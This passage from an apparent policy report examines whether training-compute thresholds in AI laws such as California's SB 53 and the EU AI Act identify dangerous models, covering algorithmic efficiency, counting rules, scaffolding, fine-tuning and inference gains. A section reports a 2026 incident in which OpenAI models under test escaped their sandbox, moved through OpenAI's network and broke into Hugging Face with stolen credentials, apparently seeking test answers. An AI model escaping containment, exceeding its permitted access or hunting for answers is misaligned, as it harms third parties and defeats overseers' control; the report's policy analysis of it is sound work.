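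Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *AI software progress*, also by Epoch AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's study of how benchmarks relate to one another describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute, but also with release date.

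Training compute and capability both rise with release date, which makes the correlation between them less useful to a regulator. To decide which models to test, a regulator needs to rank models released in the same year. Suppose the typical model gets ten times more compute and much better methods every year. Compute and capability would then correlate strongly over five years, even if compute didn't help predict which of a given year's models was most capable.

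A ranking of models by training compute can differ a lot from a ranking by capability. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, but Epoch estimates that it used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold difference can easily put two equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold. GPT-5 also used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5.

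The index may also give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A strong correlation between compute and general ability is therefore little reassurance about a model built for biology. The compute figures for the most important models are also often guesses. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one commenter pointed out that little compute data exists for closed models, especially recent ones.

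### How fast the requirement falls

For a long time the standard figure came from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fallen roughly threefold each year. The data ended in 2023, and the study covered only pre-training.

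Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and, with its main method, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, drew a line through those that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median line implied a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average implied 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author expected about a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

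In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed all of these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, counting post-training improvements, was that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He added that this guess could easily change.

The table shows what these rates would do to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

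| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's interval | 2.5 x 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | Epoch's 2024 estimate | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 x 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's interval | 4 x 10^22 | 7 months |

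Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in two years. A training run that cost $70 million at the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 would then cost $700,000, even if chips got no cheaper. Even at the old rate of threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

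These rates are based on little data. The comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4, taken literally, implies a fivefold improvement in one month, or about 244 million-fold in a year. Ho discards such outliers but admits that the remaining lines often run through only a few models. The statistical models, for their part, can wrongly assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of one such estimate, calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

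Some sources still support the lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling cost of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concluded in October that evidence from running models agrees with the older rate for training them.

Better algorithms may benefit developers who train large models more than those who train small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Earlier work put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but at small scale these innovations explained a gain of less than 10-fold. Much of the rest seems to come from improvements that raise efficiency more in larger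 training runs. For instance, the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16.

If that pattern holds, small developers gain less from new methods than the table suggests, and a compute threshold goes out of date more slowly. But the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, far below any model a law would cover. Ho also notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better training data explains more easily than scale-dependent gains do. A legislature would be unwise to count on the slow end of the range.

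### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These models included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

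This weakens the case for the 10^26 threshold, which is meant to identify the most advanced models. California's SB 53 would still cover Anthropic as a company if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but most of this year's Claude models would fall outside the law's mandatory incident reporting. The statement also weakens the case for raising the European threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues advise.

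McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts training compute. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The clarification does not establish whether the figure also includes synthetic data or the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learned.

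"Most" also allows for exceptions, and another user in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 x 10^26 and that matching it with this year's better methods would take a third as much, which is still about 10^26. Such outside estimates are uncertain, as Nesov earlier guessed 3 x 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and now thinks that was too high.

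Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, so the disclosure helps its case. It also makes Anthropic look more efficient at training than its rivals. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and revealing the figure gave competitors information that laboratories usually keep secret. The statement is credible evidence that models at or near the frontier fall below 10^26, but it gives no sign that any fall below 10^25.

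### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an attack on Hugging Face outside the scope of regulation.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack took place in July 2026, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, in order to measure their true ability. It had also isolated the models in an environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

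The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. Then, by OpenAI's account, they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

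Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED gives two reasons unrelated to compute. The law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Either reason would have exempted OpenAI even if the models had used 10^28 FLOP, so lowering the law's compute threshold alone would not have made the company report the attack. The models may also have fallen below that threshold, but OpenAI has not said how much compute they took.

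In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18 the state published its own recommendations, which the Governor's office presented as a response to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state would require reports of more kinds of incident and set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. Standards that actually applied to all companies would matter more for models below the 10^26 threshold than any change to the threshold.

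### What goes into the count

A compute total counts every operation equally, although some kinds of training improve a model far more than others. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to the analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers. Developers have since added reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems in steps.

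Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o reasoning training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. On Denain's trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond would take about 260 times as much compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering, rather than from the extra training.

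DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a second case. It scored 10 percent on a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief scientist, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It discusses pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces some of the figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, less than o1. Scaling laws predict loss from compute, so these differences in score have causes that the laws don't cover.

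Adding pre-training and reasoning-training compute together can therefore rank models in the wrong order of capability. Suppose one model gets 9 x 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 9 x 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training, for a total of 9.9 x 10^25, while another gets 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and no reasoning training. The first is probably much better at hard problems, but only the second exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

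When Epoch wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. As reasoning training takes up a larger share of training compute, leaving it out of the count would stop making sense. Including it helps, but doesn't solve the problem that one operation of reasoning training may add as much capability as many operations of pre-training.

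Distillation raises a different question: whether to count only the compute of the small "student" model or that of its large "teacher" as well. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the training compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 x 10^26 FLOP, spends 5 x 10^24 running it to produce lessons, and trains the student with 10^25. The student's total depends on the rule:

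| What the law counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 10^25 | No |
| That, plus producing the lessons | 1.5 x 10^25 | No |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 2.15 x 10^26 | Yes |

Epoch says that existing policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model. Counting the teacher's compute as well would catch capable students, but also every trivial one. A spam filter distilled with 10^20 FLOP would be assigned the teacher's entire total and classified as a frontier model. A company that distilled a rival's model wouldn't know how much compute to add.

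Synthetic data causes a similar but milder problem. A stronger model wrote much of the training text for Microsoft's phi-4, and generating it took about a quarter of the compute budget for pre-training. The EU counts this compute, but the Biden order did not. Neither clearly covers newer uses, such as when the Chinese developer Moonshot had models design whole practice environments for Kimi K2. Epoch finds that current rules also entirely exclude the compute used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

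The counting rule also affects how quickly a threshold becomes outdated. Ho points out that leaving out the teacher's compute makes a distilled model look extraordinarily efficient, which inflates estimates of progress. A law that counted the teacher's compute would become outdated more slowly, since some of the apparent tenfold yearly gain would disappear. Distillation also can't advance the frontier on its own, because someone has to train the teacher first. A compute threshold is therefore better at catching the first model with a dangerous ability than the distilled copies that follow.

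### Repairing the screen

The easiest fix is to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. This would cover every Claude model trained with compute between those amounts, and nothing McCandlish disclosed suggests that frontier models now use less than 10^25. At Ho's best guess, though, models below the new threshold would match those now at the old one after only a year, or after about two years at the threefold rate. More models would also need testing.

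A threshold could instead fall automatically as methods improve. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor g each year, the threshold after t years would be:

threshold = starting threshold / g^t

Choosing g is difficult. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, Ho's interval would put the threshold after two years between 2.5 x 10^24 and 4 x 10^21 FLOP. Companies would dispute the figure, and the evidence couldn't show who was right. Epoch adds that regular updates to the threshold would be enough only if pre-training efficiency were the only thing changing. New training methods also change the relationship between compute and capability, in ways nobody can yet measure well.

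A regulator could set the threshold from test results instead of estimating g. Each year it would test a sample of models below the threshold, find the smallest training run that had produced the dangerous ability it was testing for, and set the new threshold somewhat lower. If the smallest dangerous model had used 4 x 10^25 FLOP, for instance, the new threshold might be 2 x 10^25. The tests would also begin to show how many dangerous models the screen misses, which nobody currently knows. Regulators would have to pay for tests that mostly find nothing, and developers of small models would have to cooperate.

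The remaining fix is to add a second criterion to compute. McCandlish wants regulators to consider the size of single training runs, what models can do, and how fast AI is accelerating research. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists an adjustable 10^26 compute threshold alongside measures of company size, such as $500 million a year in AI research spending, and adds a capability requirement. For models built from other models, California's vetoed SB 1047 instead paired compute with cost. Under the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, fine-tuning a covered model could create a new covered model if it cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency.

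Pre-training loss could supplement compute as a measure, since it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. But pre-training loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, and it varies with the training mix and the format of the evaluation. Anthropic also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

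Daniel King would add benchmark scores to the compute threshold. They are the better second criterion because they would catch a capable student model regardless of its training compute. They are least useful for unreleased models. For example, the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face had no public scores, but OpenAI could have counted its compute before the test began.

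## How scaffolding, fine-tuning and inference compute lift models below the line

A model's training compute stops growing when training ends, but people can still make the model more capable. They can connect it to tools, fine-tune it, let it work longer on each task or run it alongside other models. Much of this can happen outside the company that trained it. A model that was harmless when it fell below a compute threshold may therefore become a capable agent later, without anyone having to tell a regulator.

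### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a coding test may be very different improvements, so comparing them requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. To calculate it, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, add the enhancement and measure again. They then estimate C', the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score:

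compute-equivalent gain = C' / C

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

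Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and many by more than a 20-fold increase would. Any extra training usually used less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
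|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as high |
| Running a model as an agent with memory, on a coding test | More than 10 | None | About 80 times as high |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers, on a mathematics test | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |

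These figures are dated because the models are several years old, and the team took its data from other people's papers instead of running experiments. Most of the gains are narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions and none on many other language tests. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so prompting a current model to do so should add much less. A regulator therefore can't multiply a model's training compute by 20 and treat the result as its effective compute.

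### Tools and memory

Later measurements of agents are mostly test scores, which are hard to convert into training compute. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) kept the model, hardware and time limit the same and varied only the scaffolding. The tasks were machine-learning problems on which people had already competed, so the researchers could rank each agent against human entries.

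In the simplest set-up, the model had to write a complete program in one reply and received an error message if the program failed. In the next set-up, it could read files, run code and fix its own mistakes. That change greatly improved the results of two leading open models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and also helped the weaker Gemma 4.

More elaborate scaffolding added very little. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four methods of searching for better solutions, and the largest average difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points, too small to distinguish from chance. A single agent with a few simple tools matched or beat four specialized systems on every leading model they tested. One of the specialized systems did better on average, but only on a small version of Gemma 4.

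A good basic coding environment brings out most of what a strong model can do on such tasks, which makes testing easier. But it makes compute thresholds less reliable, because the part of the scaffolding that produces the largest gain is the easiest to obtain.

Memory can matter as much as tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on an adapted one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8 percent on the standard set-up to 97.5 percent on an adapted one. The ranking also depends on the set-up, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one with 81.2 percent.

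*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference using the previous Astra model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard set-up: score and cost of the full run | Adapted set-up: score and cost of the full run |
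|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

Every result in the table comes from the same model with the same training compute. At low effort, changing only the set-up took the model from failing most of the games to solving nearly all of them. The adapted runs also cost less, so the improvement didn't come from spending more on computation. The set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so the best adapted run cost about $340 a game and the best standard run about $475.

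Other scaffolding needs more computation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a small change to an agent's instructions raised its average score in all four ARC-AGI-3 comparisons, but the agent also used more tokens. The paper leaves open whether scaffolding helps mainly by improving how a model uses its tools or by getting it to do more work.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company turned on retained reasoning and the condensing of old context. ARC Prize replied that it standardizes the set-up to compare models fairly. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but a regulator needs to know what the model can do in the best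 set-up, because someone who wants to misuse it can choose that one.

People other than the developer can also build a better set-up. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model with 176 billion parameters. The agents kept files of confirmed rules and reusable scripts, and one submission also used further reinforcement learning. The system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access.

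By the standard formula, a model of that size would need about 95 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, so it is very probably below the American threshold, though it may well be above the European one. Skill at puzzle games isn't dangerous in itself, but exploring an unfamiliar system, remembering what worked and planning the next move would also help an agent break into a computer network.

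### Fine-tuning

Developers can now put much more of their effort into post-training, the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights or if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost roughly $2.3 million at the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024.

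Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a stricter figure for American law. They would add fine-tuning to a model's total once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They start from the observation that a model's prediction error varies by about 1 percent from one training run to the next, so an improvement has to reach about 2 percent before anyone can be confident that it is real. By a standard scaling law, that takes 14.4 percent more compute:

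0.98^(-1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The weakness is that this scaling law describes pre-training. The reasoning training that probably turned GPT-4o into o1 took less than a tenth of the original compute, so it would have fallen below both thresholds despite its large effect on mathematics and science scores. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth, which exceeds the 15 percent threshold but not the one-third threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that drastically improved models using between 0.1 and 1 percent of their pre-training compute.

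A line at 15 percent or a third is still useful for catching someone who retrains a model and calls it fine-tuning. Lowering it to 1 percent would catch more of the modifications that matter, but also a huge number that don't. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have initially set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 x 10^25 operations, but only for models already trained with more than 10^26. A developer could have extensively fine-tuned a model trained with 10^25 operations without that clause applying.

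### More inference for each task

Users can often improve a model's answers by letting it reason longer or by running it many times and keeping the best result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute for a request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains then level off for most abilities, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

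To see what this costs, suppose that someone wants a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to do a coding task as well as a model trained with 10^26. In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos use, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. If that rate holds throughout, matching a tenfold increase in training takes about 27 attempts:

10^(log 10 / log 5) ≈ 27

The developer and blogger Simon Willison gives the price of GPT-6 Astra as $50 per million output tokens. Suppose the larger model has the same price and each attempt produces 200,000 tokens. One attempt then costs $10, ignoring input costs. If both developers divide their compute between parameters and data most efficiently, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so an attempt with the smaller model should cost about $3.16.

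| | Model trained with 10^25 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training (2024 estimate) | $7 million | $70 million |
| Attempts per task | 27 | 1 |
| Cost per task | About $85 | $10 |

The smaller model costs $63 million less to train but about $75 more per task, so the larger one becomes cheaper overall after roughly 840,000 tasks. A company with millions of customers would therefore train the larger model. But a group that wants to carry out one cyberattack would run far fewer tasks, and the extra $75 per task wouldn't deter it from using the smaller one.

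Adding inference to the training total would make no difference to a compute threshold. The smaller model would have about 290 billion parameters, and its 27 attempts would take about 3 x 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore want the law to convert the extra inference into the training it replaces. At their exchange rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times its normal inference would count as one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

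Their conversion is logical but would be very hard to use. A developer can't know before training the most compute any customer will use on a request, so it would lose the early certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive. The same model would also have different compute totals for different users. Pistillo and Villalobos also concede that enforcement would be difficult in mathematics and coding, where hundreds of smaller models could become relevant.

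The exchange rate is uncertain too, because it comes from studies published between 2022 and 2024, before most models had learned to reason at length. It also depends on picking out the good answer. Brilliantov and colleagues found that when an agent made many independent attempts, the attempt it chose scored almost 7 percentile points below the best one it had produced. Repeated attempts should help most with hacking, where it is easy to check whether a program got in, and least with work such as designing a pathogen, where checking each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory.

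### Several models working together

*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm commentary by Zach Harned, describes an early attempt to combine models. Researchers let six open models see one another's answers, and the combination beat GPT-4o on a test of how well people would like its replies and was cheaper to run. None of the six had crossed 10^26 FLOP, and Harned found it unclear how existing thresholds would treat the combination.

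Pleasing a reader is a long way from working alone for days, and teams of agents have done poorly on longer tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues measured how often their agents' entries were good enough for a medal in the original human competitions:

| Arrangement | Entries good enough for a medal |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% |
| One agent that can delegate to helpers | 45.2% |
| Three independent agents | 52.4% |
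| Three agents that send one another messages | 33.3% |

The margins of error are wide, and each group of three shared one machine, which may have slowed it down. But these results give a regulator no reason to worry more about three copies of a strong agent than about one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more plausible danger, in which a capable agent gets specialist knowledge from a different model.

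### What the law counts

A legislature could not sensibly add up the training compute of every model in a product, since a harmless assistant may use a dozen small ones. But counting each model's compute separately misses most of what people do to a model after training.

| Route | Who controls it | Whether a compute count includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, memory and other scaffolding | The developer, a company that builds on the model, or a user | No |
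| Fine-tuning by the original developer | The developer | Yes in California; yes in the EU if it happens before release |
| Fine-tuning by someone else | Anyone with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service | The EU makes the modifier a provider above one third; California's definition seems to leave out small modifications |
| More inference per task | Whoever pays to run the model | No |
| Several models together | Anyone with access to them | Unclear |

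*Beyond Training*, the 2026 study that accepts compute as a pre-screen, examined the EU's AI Act, the revoked Biden order and Britain's emerging code of practice, none of which attaches a duty to inference. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model already above the compute threshold must still assess and reduce the model's risks, including those from what it can do with extra time and tools. But if a model is below the threshold, no amount of inference brings it into the regime.

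The study also rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people use models. Large commercial providers already have working technology for fifteen of them, but the rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it would satisfy a regulator. It also assumes a cooperative company and users of low to medium skill. The study found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the controls built into it.

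### Rules for what happens after training

One remedy is to retest a model after a material change, such as a new tool or a round of reinforcement learning. Developers know when they make such changes, so a regulator can reasonably ask them for a new test. But this would miss gains from someone else's software, which raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 70 points with no change to the model. Retesting at fixed intervals, with the best scaffolding then available, would catch such gains. Anthropic's 2024 policy worked partly this way, with a new test after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation.

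In a two-stage regime, however, a model below the threshold is never tested in the first place. To cover such models, a regulator could set the screen low enough to leave room for later improvements. If the regulator is concerned about what an unaided model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, and enhancements are typically worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, the screen should be between 5 x 10^24 and 2 x 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold falls within that range. The calculation is rough because the estimates of those gains date from 2023, but it supports a screen nearer 10^25 than 10^26.

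Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar margin, called a safety buffer, for the tests themselves. A developer would add safeguards when a model's ability was still somewhat below the dangerous level, in case someone enhanced it later. If an agent becomes dangerous when it can complete 16-hour hacking tasks, for example, the developer might add safeguards when it can complete 8-hour ones. A buffer leads to more false positives, and nobody knows how large it should be. It also can't make up for a badly chosen test set-up. A tester who ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort on the standard set-up would have reported 17.5 percent, and no reasonable buffer would cover the gap between that and 98 percent.

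The vetoed SB 1047 would have partly covered scaffolding. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that it treated a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative of that model. The bill would have covered an agent built on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not one built on a smaller model.

Duties on deployers, the companies that run a model or build products on it, would cover agents of either kind. Epoch AI gives Claude Code as an example of a product whose tools make the underlying model a far better programmer, and suggests regulating such applications where the risk is greatest. For instance, a company that gives an agent access to hospital networks could have to test the whole system before using it. The duty would then fall on the people who know which tools the agent has. Requiring the same testing from every small firm that connects a chatbot to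 a calendar would be wasteful, so the duty should depend on what the agent can do and what it has access to.

Cloud companies could help by keeping records and checking who their largest customers are. *Beyond Training* notes that this is harder for inference than for training. A training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by other programs. Inspecting these requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy.

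None of this applies to someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. Frieder's system needed neither a cloud provider nor an internet connection, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already copied. For open models, the test before release matters most, and evaluators should run it with good tools, ample inference compute and some fine-tuning of their own.

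## Whether dangerous capability can be forecast before training

A deciding test can only be run once a model exists. By then, the developer has already rented the chips, decided how well to guard them, and either hired people to build safeguards or failed to. The trained model can also be stolen, and the developer's own staff can use it before anyone outside the company knows about it. A developer therefore has to prepare for a test result months before there is one.

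In 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. The model could not be tested before it was trained, so Anthropic based the decision on what it expected the model to be able to do.

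One of the principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that companies should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. An assessment at the start of training can only be a forecast. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter because the results come too late, and California's SB 53 likewise gives preference to definitions that people can apply before training. This objection to relying on capability would be much weaker if developers could forecast dangerous abilities well.

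### From compute to loss

Developers can already predict one property of an unbuilt model very well, namely its loss, or prediction error. They train a series of small models and fit a curve to the results:

loss = floor + a / C^b

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants estimated from the small runs. The floor is the error that remains however long training lasts, because text is never perfectly predictable.

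Suppose every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor, which makes b about 0.1. If a run of 10^23 FLOP ends 0.40 above the floor and a run of 10^24 ends 0.32 above it, the developer can expect 0.26 at 10^25 and 0.20 at 10^26. The two small runs together use about 1 percent as much compute as the 10^26 run. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI says it accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the model's compute.

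### From loss to tasks

A regulator cares whether a model can break into a network, but pre-training loss is a poor guide to that, partly because it doesn't reflect reasoning training. Even without reasoning training, abilities often seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered an explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the task. If a task has 20 steps and one slip ruins it, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting a single step right, multiplied by itself 20 times:

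| Success on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves from 80 to 90 percent accuracy on each step of a task has halved its errors, but an evaluator who scores only finished tasks will see it go from almost always failing to usually failing. Improving again, to 99 percent, makes it usually succeed.

This suggests that a forecaster should measure success on each step, where progress is smooth, and calculate the success rate for the whole task. But the calculation magnifies small errors in the forecast for each step. If a task has 20 steps and the forecast success rate per step is 97 percent when the true rate is 99, the forecaster expects the model to finish 54 percent of the tasks, and it finishes 82 percent. Simple multiplication can also be too pessimistic because real agents notice and fix some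 of their errors. The jump in completed tasks can still be dangerous even if it is called a mirage, because the harm from a 20-step attack depends on whether the attacker completes it.

Multiple-choice tests pose a separate difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues described in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Larger models predictably give more probability to the right answer. But the score depends on whether the right answer is more probable than each wrong one, and the probability of a particular wrong answer can rise or fall with scale. For example, the right answer might rise from 30 to 40 percent while a wrong answer rises from 35 to 45, so the model still gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

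### Forecasts from existing models

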